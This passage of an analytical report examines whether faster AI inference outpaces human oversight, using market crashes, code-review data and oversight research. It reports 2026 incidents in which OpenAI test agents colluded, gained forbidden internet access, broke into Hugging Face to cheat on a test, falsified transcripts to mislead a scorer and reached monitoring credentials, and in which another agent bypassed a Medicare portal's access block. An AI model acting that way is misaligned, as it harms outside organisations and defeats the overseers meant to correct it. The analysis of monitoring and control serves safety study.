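| Fix for a software flaw to its first use in attacks, average | not listed | −7 days | Positive Technologies |
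| First access to discovery, median | 11 days (2024) | 14 days | Mandiant |

Attackers are getting faster, but the figures don't show how much of this comes from AI, let alone from faster inference. Mandiant attributes the quicker handovers to some groups working together directly instead of selling access on underground markets. CrowdStrike attributes quicker breakouts partly to AI, but it also sells protection against them.

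The minus sign in the fourth row means that attackers typically exploited a flaw a week before a fix was available. Installing fixes faster can't prevent such an attack. A faster model might help defenders find the flaw earlier, but it would help attackers in the same way.

For years, defenders aimed to detect an intrusion within one minute, investigate it within ten and deal with it within 60, according to Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026), an article on a security blog. A team that takes the full hour is now too late to stop the average breakout. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) mentions an intrusion in which thieves started copying data within four minutes.

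Many defenders are much further behind than that. The median time to discovery, 14 days, is about 700 times the average breakout time. The two figures cover different mixes of cases, because Mandiant's includes spies who hide for months, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. A model that investigates an alert in one minute instead of ten does not help during the two weeks before anyone notices the intrusion. Defenders have improved since 2015, when the median was 146 days, according to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

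### Does speed favour attack or defence?

Attackers have reason to expect a faster model to help them more than it helps defenders. They choose when to start, and a failed attempt usually does them little harm, so they can let an agent act without asking anyone. A defender could do more harm than the intruder by wrongly shutting down a hospital's network, and so wants a person to approve that decision. Defenders also have to protect every way in, because an attacker needs only one.

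But a defender controls the network and can watch all of it. Rapid activity is easy to notice, and Anthropic eventually detected GTG-1002 because of its sustained activity. This may be why criminals optimize for speed and espionage groups for persistence, a difference described in Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). An espionage group that wants to stay hidden for months has little use for a model that generates 750 tokens per second. Sellers can also offer their fastest models to trusted defenders first.

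OpenAI's use of Ultrafast is an example of faster defence, though it covers system failures in general, not only attacks. Engineers remain responsible for judgement and for deploying any fix the model helps prepare. OpenAI says the process takes a fraction of the time but gives no measurements.

If both sides have the same fast model, Amdahl's law applies to each. The side that spends a larger share of its time generating text gains more, but at very high speeds the side that waits less for tools, networks and people wins. Suppose an attacker needs 29 minutes to spread and spends half of that time generating text. To investigate, the defender generates 80,000 tokens, spends five minutes using tools and waits five minutes for an engineer to decide.

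| Both sides use | Attacker spreads after | Defender responds after |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 54 tokens/s | 29 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Ultrafast, 750 tokens/s | 16 minutes | 12 minutes |

Here, speeding up both sides equally lets the defender win instead of lose, because the defender had more text to generate. If the engineer took ten minutes to decide instead of five, the defender would need about 17 minutes and lose again. Against a 27-second breakout, any decision that has to wait for a person comes too late. The defender would have to let software isolate a suspicious computer immediately and accept some false alarms.

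A defender can also slow the contest down, much as a batch auction does. For example, a company could block new accounts from its backups for an hour. An intruder who has to create such an account can't reach the backups in 27 seconds, however fast the model is, and the defender has an hour to find the intrusion. Honest employees would have to wait too, so this makes sense only for actions that are rarely urgent.

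## What goes wrong when automated systems interact faster than people can react?

Automated systems can do damage that none of their owners want when each reacts to what the others have just done. This differs from a contest, where each side wants its system to hurt the other.

Suppose two online shops sell the same rare book for £20. One shop's program sets its price 1% below the other's. The second shop has no copy and would have to buy one to fill an order, so its program charges 20% more than the first shop. Each rule is sensible by itself, but together they multiply the price by 0.99 × 1.2 = 1.188 in each round of updates. After seven rounds the book costs £67, and after sixty it costs more than £600,000. The owners have weeks to notice if the programs update once a day, but if they update every second, the price gets that high within a minute.

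In general, if each round multiplies an error by *g* and takes time *T*, and a person needs time *H* to notice and step in, then

growth before anyone steps in = *g*^(*H*/*T*).

Running everything faster shortens *T* but does not by itself change *g*. If *g* is below one, the error shrinks each round, and faster systems make it disappear sooner. If *g* is above one, the error grows each round, and faster systems do more damage before somebody intervenes. Speed can also raise *g* if the people who would normally counteract the error can't act in time. Financial markets have the longest record of both effects.

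### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On that afternoon the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell 900 points in less than five minutes and recovered most of the loss in the next fifteen. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) contains their joint findings. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the findings at length and add their own analysis of every trade in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. In New York time, the crash went like this:

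1. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. Fast trading firms and other buyers took the contracts at first. Some of them bought E-minis and sold the matching shares at the same time, which passed the pressure on to the stock market.
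3. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The fast firms had stopped accumulating and quickly sold about 2,000 that they had bought earlier, while the price fell further.
4. At 2:45:28 fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained, less than 1% of the number that morning. The price then dropped 12.75 points, a little over 1%, in about half a second.
5. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange didn't match any.
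6. Trading resumed at 2:45:33 with an auction. The price steadied and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

The sale program contained a feedback loop, because it sold more when volume rose, and its own sales added to volume whenever traders passed the contracts on to each other. Suppose each contract it sold changed hands *k* times within the next minute, counting the program's own sale. The program would then sell another 0.09 × *k* contracts in response to each one it sold. That number stays below one unless *k* exceeds 11, so the rule alone was unlikely to cause runaway selling. But if *k* were 5, the program would end up selling about two thirds more than if *k* were 1.

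The last plunge involved a more dangerous loop. Many traders leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the next trader's level. According to CME Group, the exchange's owner, the last 6 points of the fall took five milliseconds and came from stop orders for about 400 contracts. This chain soon stops when there are plenty of buyers. But if only 1% of the buy orders remain, the same sale moves the price roughly a hundred times as far. If selling 100 contracts would have triggered one further sale before, it can now trigger about a hundred.

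### Did speed cause the crash?

Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders. Together, these accounts made about a third of all E-mini trades by volume on the three days before the crash. The traders did not change their behavior when prices fell. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. They tended to buy just before prices rose, and they took most of the remaining offers at a price before it moved. An earlier version of the Kirilenko paper, from 2014, concluded that the high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding to trade ahead of everyone else.

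Some people dispute how much the big sale mattered. The data firm Nanex found that the program mostly placed orders that waited for buyers, and did most of its selling after the price had reached bottom. Later research that Kirilenko and colleagues cite found that half of its orders demanded an immediate trade. Either way, the halt came 13 minutes after the program started, which was long enough for a person to notice the falling price and stop selling.

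Markets can also crash slowly. In October 1987, American shares lost more than a fifth of their value in one day, partly because many investors followed rules that made them sell more as prices fell. In 2010, speed mattered most in the final half second. If the exchange had processed stop orders at one contract per second, 400 contracts would have taken more than six minutes, and buyers attracted by the low price would have had time to arrive and could have stopped the chain of orders.

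This also explains why a halt of only five seconds could work. It stopped the chain but let new buyers enter orders. CME Group (2010) credits the halt with bringing back buyers and leading to the recovery. The exchange is praising its own safeguard, and the price might have turned anyway, but the timing supports the claim, which is about as much as research on a single event can show.

The halt covered only the E-mini, however. Shares kept trading even though many of their buyers had withdrawn. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., traders made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% above or below those of 2:40. The only bids left for some sell orders were one-penny placeholders, which firms had never expected anyone to accept. Exchanges later cancelled many of these trades. American exchanges have since added automatic halts for individual shares. But a halt traps people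 who urgently need to trade, and traders who expect one may rush to sell before it starts.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two years later, a single firm nearly destroyed itself without any panic among other traders. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital received 212 small orders from customers. According to the SEC's order against the firm, its routing software sent millions of orders to the market in response over 45 minutes, resulting in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million per minute, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

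Knight Capital's software normally split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when it had filled the total. A technician had installed new code but missed one of the servers. According to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the old code on that server depended on a counter that Knight had since moved elsewhere in the program, and nobody had retested the code after the move. The server therefore kept sending orders after it had bought or sold enough. It failed because it had lost the feedback that should have stopped it, not because a feedback loop amplified errors.

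Speed increased Knight's loss but did not cause the mistake. Knight lost about $115 per trade on average. At one trade per second, the faulty server would have made 2,700 trades in 45 minutes and lost about $310,000, assuming the same average loss. Knight also had much more time to respond than people need to react. The SEC found that Knight did not act on automatic emails that identified an error before the market opened. Knight also lacked a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have caught the problem almost at once.

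### Does a market change in kind below one second?

In both cases people had minutes to act. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, argue that a market behaves in a new way, not just faster, at timescales below about one second, where people can't intervene.

Their preprint, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), describes the evidence. They searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8% that took less than 1.5 seconds and contained at least ten steps in one direction without a reversal. They found 18,520, some as short as 25 milliseconds. They then tested whether the sizes of these crashes and spikes followed a power law, in which doubling the size of a move always makes it rarer by the same factor. Power laws are common in markets, and one fitted the events that lasted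 a second or more very well. The fit broke down as they included shorter events, at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realize that her king is in checkmate, so Johnson and colleagues think the change marks the point where people can no longer take part and only machines are trading.

One proposed explanation is a model of crowding. If there are more possible strategies than traders, the traders mostly act independently and their orders largely cancel out. If there are fewer strategies than traders, many traders use the same strategy and buy or sell together. With 1,000 traders acting independently, the typical gap between the numbers of buy and sell orders is about √1,000, or 32. With only 16 strategies among the same traders, the gap in the model is 144 to 204. According to this explanation, very fast programs crowd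 together because they have to be simple, which leaves them few strategies.

The power law does break down in the data, but attributing this to the absence of people is an interpretation. The data didn't identify who traded, and Johnson and colleagues say that others may find different explanations. Part of the change might come from the statistical test itself. Events lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds are about ten times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000, so lowering the cut-off adds a lot of data, and a larger sample makes it easier to reject any simple pattern. However, Johnson and colleagues report that other statistical measures show the same transition.

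### Order types or thin markets?

*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) attributes such events to a more mundane cause, the rules about where an order may trade. It examines 5,140 events that met the same definition, from four turbulent months in 2008 and 2010.

American shares trade on many exchanges. The rules protect the best price displayed on each exchange, but not the next-best prices behind it. Suppose buyers on exchange A want 100 shares at $10.00, 400 at $9.95 and 400 at $9.80, while buyers on exchange B want 100 at $10.00 and 5,000 at $9.99. A trader with 1,000 shares to sell can send 100 to B and the other 900 to A, marked as an intermarket sweep order, which A executes immediately without checking prices elsewhere. The price on A falls by 2%, although B has enough buyers at $9.99 for all 900 shares.

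Golub and colleagues attribute 68% of the events to sweep orders and 5% to a similar problem when exchanges forward orders to each other. They could not classify the other 27%. In one example, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds and then immediately rebounded. Of the 58 trades in that fall, the last 57 were labeled as sweeps.

On this account, one hasty trader can cause a mini-crash without a crowd of programs reacting to each other. Johnson and colleagues argued against blaming regulation because spikes were as common as crashes, but the rule that Golub and colleagues criticize works the same way in both directions. However, the label on a trade doesn't show why somebody sent the order, so several programs reacting to each other could produce the same record. Golub and colleagues suspect high-frequency traders, because ordinary investors can't normally send sweep orders.

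*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) links these events to a shortage of buyers and sellers. It counts 526 of them among 100 heavily traded American shares in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, though nearly a third of the 2021 total came from American Airlines shares on one day during a buying frenzy. The gap between buying and selling prices usually widened before an event began, and the largest jumps came with little trading. Most events occurred just after the start or end of normal trading hours, when traders cancel many orders. Because the pattern was similar in 2007–2008, 2014 and 2021, Henrichs and colleagues conclude that it doesn't depend on the mix of people and machines.

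That is evidence against a special all-machine phase, but it is weaker because fast programs already did much of the trading in the earliest period. People shouting prices at each other could hardly complete ten trades in a second and a half, so these events require speed almost by definition. Thin trading and order rules probably explain when and where they happen.

### Language models in the loop

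Language models are too slow for these chains and for the races between trading firms. But they can interact in far more settings than trading programs can, for example when they negotiate purchases, answer each other's emails or change shared software.

Suppose two agents exchange 200-token messages, and an error in their estimate of demand grows by 2% with each message. A person checks after one minute.

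| Output speed | Wait before each message | Messages in a minute | Error grows to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 tokens/s | none | 16 | 1.4 times |
| 750 tokens/s | none | 225 | 86 times |
| 54 tokens/s | 3.1 s | 9 | 1.2 times |
| 750 tokens/s | 3.1 s | 18 | 1.4 times |

Zhu and colleagues estimate that the time to first token in Codex is 3.1 seconds. Faster output could turn a small mistake into a large one before anybody looks, but only if the other delays, such as this one, are short. These delays annoy users, but they also unintentionally give people time to catch mistakes.

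Crowding may be worse among language models than among trading programs, because thousands of customers can use copies with identical weights. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading systems could lead firms to take similar positions and react alike in a crisis, making it worse. Copies of a model don't always act alike, since they have different prompts and sample their tokens at random, and nobody knows how many distinct strategies they follow in practice. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) recommends that engineers design AI explicitly for interaction with other machines, and that regulators protect the diversity of these systems.

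The remedies used in automated trading are harder to apply to AI agents, even though the dangers are similar. An exchange sees every order, can stop all trading in a contract at once, and can cancel absurd trades afterwards. Agents from different companies that deal with each other over the internet have no common operator with these powers, and nobody can recall a leaked document. A company can still build halts into its own systems, for instance by making an agent wait after an unusual number of transactions. Knight could have used a similar check, comparing the 212 orders it was processing with the millions it was sending out.

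### A flash war

The military analyst Paul Scharre applies the lesson of the Flash Crash to weapons in his 2018 book *Army of None*. If two rival countries deploy autonomous weapons near each other, one system might mistake a manoeuvre for an attack and fire, and the other would fire back. The exchange could escalate into a "flash war" before any commander understood what had started it. No outside authority could pause the fighting the way a stock exchange can halt trading.

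The main objection is that governments can leave the decision to attack to people, and have strong reasons to, whereas stop orders execute automatically. Ships and aircraft also take minutes or hours to get into position. This makes a flash war between fleets much less likely than one between computer networks, where the first moves can take milliseconds. Gizmodo's *A new digital world is emerging that's too fast for us* reports that Johnson had the same worry about cyberwarfare in 2013. But a government that fears losing its defences in the first minute may decide it can't wait for a person, particularly if it thinks its rival won't wait either. The two could agree on a pause in advance, but each would have to trust the other to observe it, whereas traders have no choice when an exchange stops matching orders.

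## Can people oversee a model that acts faster than they can follow?

Putting a person in charge of an automated system, whether it controls weapons or edits software, helps only if that person can keep up. How fast the system can run before they fall behind depends on whether they have to read everything a model writes, check its finished work, or stop it before it does damage.

### Reading everything

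*Why We Need More Compute for Inference* implies that people read about 5.6 tokens per second. At that rate, it would take about 10 people to read everything one copy of GPT-5.6 Sol writes at its Standard speed of 54 tokens per second, and about 135 at its Ultrafast speed of 750. If the model runs day and night and the readers work eight-hour shifts, the company would need to hire about 30 people for Standard or 400 for Ultrafast. A single reader already falls far behind at Standard speed, and Ultrafast requires about 14 times as many readers.

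A company can ask people to read a random sample instead. This works well for estimating how often a model misbehaves, because the accuracy of the estimate depends on how many passages people read, not on what share of the total, but it is likely to miss a single passage that matters. If only one passage in a day's output reveals a dangerous plan, a reader who works as long as the model runs has about a one in ten chance of seeing it at Standard speed, and one in 135 at Ultrafast.

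### Reviewing finished work

Checking results takes much less time than reading every step that led to them, but reviewers still have a limited capacity. If *a* pieces of work arrive per week and reviewers can check *c*, then whenever *a* is larger than *c*,

backlog after *t* weeks = (*a* − *c*) × *t*.

Suppose a software team writes 100 changes per week and its reviewers can check 100. The team then adopts AI tools and writes 310 changes per week, but adds only enough reviewers to check 150. The backlog grows by 160 changes every week. After ten weeks it stands at 1,600, and a new change waits almost 11 weeks for review. The backlog will keep growing until the team writes fewer changes, adds more reviewers or checks less carefully.

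Delays become serious even before work arrives faster than people can check it. If reviewers can check *c* changes per day and *a* arrive per day, a change spends an average of 1/(*c* − *a*) days waiting and under review in the simplest model of a queue, where arrivals and review times vary at random. For reviewers who can check 10 changes per day, that average is a fifth of a day when 5 arrive per day, one day when 9 arrive, and ten days when 9.9 arrive.

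Faster inference can push a team over this limit, though it speeds up work less than the vendors' figures suggest. In the everyday programming sessions that Zhu and colleagues measured, 14 times the output speed would complete requests only about 1.6 times as fast, because tools also take time. If developers used all the time saved to make new requests, the workload of reviewers at 70% of their capacity would rise to 112%. Running 1.6 times as many copies at the old speed would have the same effect.

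### A company that doubled its output

The growth rates in the example come from a real company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied it using records from 802 developers. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to help double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the shared code. By April 2026, developers were writing 2.09 times as many pull requests per person as in early 2025. Total volume had grown 3.1-fold because the company also had more developers, but the number of people reviewing had grown only 1.5-fold.

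| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Letting software do much of the reviewing kept the company's backlog from growing without limit. For every 100 pull requests the company used to have, it now has 310. The number that get no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. The number that reviewers commented on rose from about 39 to about 65, but this was a much smaller share of the total. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests per month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

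The quality measures barely changed. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

This is decent evidence that the code did not suddenly get much worse, but weaker evidence that the reviews were still any good. A lenient reviewer merges bad code as readily as good code, so the merge rate would likely stay steady whether the code was fine or the reviewers had stopped looking. Somebody has to notice a fault before undoing a change, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. The AI reviewers may also have caught as much as people used to, or many of the earlier human reviews may have caught very little, and the data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

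The study also does not isolate output speed. It compares developers before and after they started using AI, and most of the period came before the fast services of 2026. Even the effect of AI is uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt it. The main estimate from He and colleagues is that AI made a given developer 1.46 times as productive by this measure, and that changes affecting everyone account for the rest of the doubling.

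*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a similar pattern in the code of 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who direct many agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so part of the gap reflects how they already worked. Reviewers also wrote about half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024, on both human-written and AI-written code, which suggests that they were generally short of time.

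### What happens to people who supervise machines

Psychologists and engineers studied this kind of supervision long before language models existed. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move in steps around a clock face for two hours and press a key whenever it jumped twice its usual distance. These jumps were rare, and people missed noticeably more of them after the first half-hour.

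People are more likely to miss a system's failures when it usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people do three tasks at once in a flight simulation, including watching an automatic system for failures. After about 20 minutes, people whose system's reliability stayed constant caught far fewer failures than those whose system's reliability varied. But when watching the system was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures in both conditions. This suggests that an engineer whose only task is supervising one agent may do it well, while one who supervises six agents between meetings probably won't.

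Lisanne Bainbridge's essay *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argues that if a computer decides more quickly than a person and takes more factors into account, the person can't check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, however well they concentrate. They can at most judge whether its decisions look acceptable. This applies to a person supervising GPT-5.6 Sol at 54 tokens per second as well as at 750.

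He and colleagues apply the same literature to code review, noting its warning that people come to rely too much on automation when they can't keep up with it. But none of these older experiments varied the speed of an AI model, and programmers can reread a change, while Mackworth's volunteers could not replay the clock. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how attention fails than of how fast a model's output would have to be for it to fail.

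### Stopping an agent in time

To limit damage, a person doesn't have to read or review everything, but has to react before the agent has done too much. Roughly,

actions before a stop = action rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to halt).

Suppose an agent begins deleting files that it should have left alone, one file per call to the model. A typical call in Codex takes 6.1 seconds, or 3.3 seconds with 14 times the output speed, if the deletion itself takes no time. An engineer needs five minutes to notice, four to decide that something is wrong and one to shut the agent down:

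| Total time to stop the agent | Files lost at the original speed | Files lost at 14× output speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 98 | 182 |
| 1 day | 14,000 | 26,000 |
| 1 week | 99,000 | 183,000 |

Making the model 14 times faster less than doubles the damage, but taking a week to notice instead of ten minutes multiplies it about a thousandfold. An agent with no other delays could do 14 times the damage at the higher output speed. Speed would matter less if all the harm came from the first file, because it would be done before anyone could react at either speed.

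The time a person needs to decide is hard to shorten because someone who hasn't been following closely first has to understand the situation. In an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers of a simulated automated car took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control when asked in a non-emergency. They only had to look at the road to understand the situation, while someone who takes over from an agent may have to work out what it has done across several computers over the past hour.

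### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for a way to cheat on the test. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models find and exploit software flaws, and some of its tasks were impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

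Nobody stopped them in time, which makes it tempting to conclude that they moved too fast for human oversight. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives dates that point to a different explanation:

- **Late May:** An internal team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A security tool flags unusual activity by agents in an earlier run. Staff trace it to the ExploitGym test and advise that the run can continue.
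- **5 July:** After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and take that service offline.
- **7 July:** Cybersecurity tests resume.
- **8 July:** Agents in the new tests gain access to the internet.
- **11–13 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing who is behind it.
- **17 July:** OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data.
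- **19–20 July:** A further alert leads OpenAI to discover that the attackers were its own agents.

OpenAI staff had seen warning signs about six weeks before the break-in, and two weeks before it they looked into the 27 June alert. They had enough time to react but misjudged what they saw. If all the agents had run at half speed, the five days from 8 July to the end of the attack would have become ten. The attack would then have ended on 18 July, still before the alert that led OpenAI to the truth. If staff had halted the tests on 27 June until they understood what the agents were doing, they would probably have prevented the attack, however fast the agents ran.

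The agents' pace wasn't extraordinary either. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds across all the agents. A single agent acting every 6.1 seconds could do as much in about 30 hours. The count covers only actions Hugging Face could recover, so the true pace was higher, and at times it rose well above the average.

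Even the messages came slowly enough to read, at about one every six seconds on average. If each message had 50 tokens, two people reading at a time could have kept up outside the busiest hours, although long files would have required more readers. But the incident response leaders didn't grasp how important the communication between agents was, so they had no reason to assign anyone to read it.

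The number of agents seems to have mattered more than the speed of each. METR found that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone, partly because some put their own task at risk to run experiments that gave the others information. The number of agents also made the later investigation harder. METR's three researchers had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

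The agents' speed mattered more to Hugging Face than to OpenAI. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that the agents gained administrator control over several Hugging Face clusters (groups of linked computers) in under 13 hours, during a weekend. At half speed the same steps would have taken about a day, so a defender might have had time to stop the agents. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face writes that such attacks operate "at machine speed", and that a serious alarm now reaches one of its staff within minutes on any day of the week.

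Faster inference could also indirectly make models more likely to look for ways around the rules, by letting them reason more in the same amount of time. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the unauthorized message board when it allowed them more reasoning. A faster model can reason more in a test with a time limit, but not in one with a token limit. It isn't certain that the extra reasoning was the cause, because participation also rose with the difficulty of the task, and agents presumably reason for longer about hard tasks.

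### Medicare's statistics

The second case involved far fewer agents and a much longer delay. On 18 June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. When a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the restriction and opened files that weren't public. OpenAI told Information Age that the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence of access to patient records (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

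OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, 54 days later, according to TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* (2026). It was reviewing its agents' past behaviour after the Hugging Face attack when it made the discovery. It told the Australian government 30 days after that, by email to a public mailbox. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the government had not noticed the access either, and the prime minister said the investigation would examine why.

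Output speed had almost nothing to do with this. If the agent had needed an hour to reach the files, a copy 14 times slower would have needed 14 hours, and OpenAI would still have found out in August. No model contributed to the 30-day delay between the discovery and the email. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologized to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October and promised additional monitoring and immediate notification of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

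### Asking before acting

A company can require an agent to get a person's approval before it does anything consequential, such as deleting data, spending money or changing a system that customers use. The agent then causes no harm through these actions while people are still deciding, however fast it thinks.

A faster agent can make more approval requests than one person can review. Suppose 5% of an agent's actions need approval, each decision takes two minutes, and the agent does other work while it waits. An agent that acts every 6.1 seconds makes about 30 requests per hour, which take 59 minutes to decide, so one supervisor can barely keep up. An agent that acts every 3.3 seconds makes about 55, which take 109 minutes. The company can hire a second supervisor or make the agent wait, but the supervisor is also strongly tempted to approve requests without reading them.

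Somebody also has to decide in advance which actions are consequential. A list limited to payments and deletions would have missed the Medicare case, in which the agent was looking up statistics, but requiring approval for every website visit would produce far too many requests. Approval is also less useful when the approver doesn't fully understand what they are approving, as the decision of 27 June shows.

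### Limiting the rate of actions

An operator can limit how fast a model acts without slowing its reasoning, for example by letting it reason at 750 tokens per second but take only one outside action per minute. In the ten minutes the engineer needs to stop the agent, it would then delete 10 files instead of 182. A rate limit is easy to enforce and, unlike an approval, doesn't depend on anyone's judgement in the moment.

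However, limiting how fast each agent acts does little if there are many agents. At one action per minute each, 1,200 agents take 12,000 actions in ten minutes, so the operator has to limit the total rate as well. Rate limits also don't make up for slow detection. In the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the Medicare access, an agent limited to one action per minute could have taken almost 78,000 actions.

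Limiting how fast a model can act so that people can follow it gives up some of the speed the customer is paying for. This matters little for an agent that spends most of its time reasoning, but a lot for one that defends a network against an intruder who can act at full speed.

### Halting automatically

Software can stop an agent when it does something unusual, as exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. If the halt takes ten seconds, the agent in the example deletes two or three files before it stops. OpenAI's new rules still leave the decision to stop an agent mostly to people. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. If those staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI is also developing a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

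If everyone meets these goals, the two half-hours add up to at most one hour. That is far shorter than the two weeks between the alert of 27 June and the break-in, but in an hour one agent at 6.1 seconds per action can still take 590 actions, and 700 agents can take more than 400,000. The new rule does, however, require staff to show that there is no problem if they want a test to continue, whereas on 27 June they could let it continue because they saw no need to stop it.

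False alarms are the main objection to automatic halts. Suppose one run in 10,000 is dangerous, and an alarm system catches 99% of dangerous runs but also goes off in 1% of harmless ones. It produces about 100 false alarms for each real one. If every alarm halts the work, engineers will want to make the system less sensitive, and if people review each alarm before halting the work, they will come to expect false ones. A sudden halt can also do harm, for example by leaving a database half converted to a new format.

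### Monitoring with other models

Another model is the only overseer that can read as fast as a model writes. The monitoring model doesn't need to generate text at the same speed, because it can process a long passage in parallel and write a verdict of a few tokens. A monitor at Standard speed could therefore check the output of an agent on Ultrafast, as long as it had enough computing power.

A person then reads only what the monitor flags. One reader can keep up with a single agent if the monitor flags less than about 10% of its text at Standard speed, or less than 0.75% at Ultrafast. Hugging Face used language models to detect the attack and to reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events. It says the reconstruction took hours instead of the usual days.

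OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, which examines agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the company is judging its own system, and it already knew what to look for. An outside group could test the claim more fairly by hiding a new kind of misconduct among ordinary runs and seeing how quickly the monitor finds it.

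A monitoring model with the same weights as the agent may share its blind spots. Safety filters can also stop a monitor from examining an attack. Hugging Face first tried commercial models for its analysis, but their filters blocked the attack data, so it had to switch to an open model on its own computers.

An agent may also try to mislead the monitor. METR found that agents had made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, wrongly believing that an automated scorer would read them. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the records its monitors ultimately receive. However, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from a security monitoring tool. A monitor therefore has to run where the agents can't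 reach it, regardless of how fast they act.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act says that providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that companies use to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

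- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems,
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output,
- interpret the output correctly,
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output, and
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

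These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and to match the system's risks and autonomy, but it sets no maximum speed and no time within which a person must be able to react, and it doesn't require anyone to approve each decision. A regulator could argue that a stop button isn't effective if the system can do all its damage before anyone presses it, but courts haven't yet settled how widely that argument applies. The article would probably not have applied to either of the 2026 incidents. OpenAI was testing models internally, which the Act largely exempts, and neither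 searching for medical statistics nor solving security puzzles is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.
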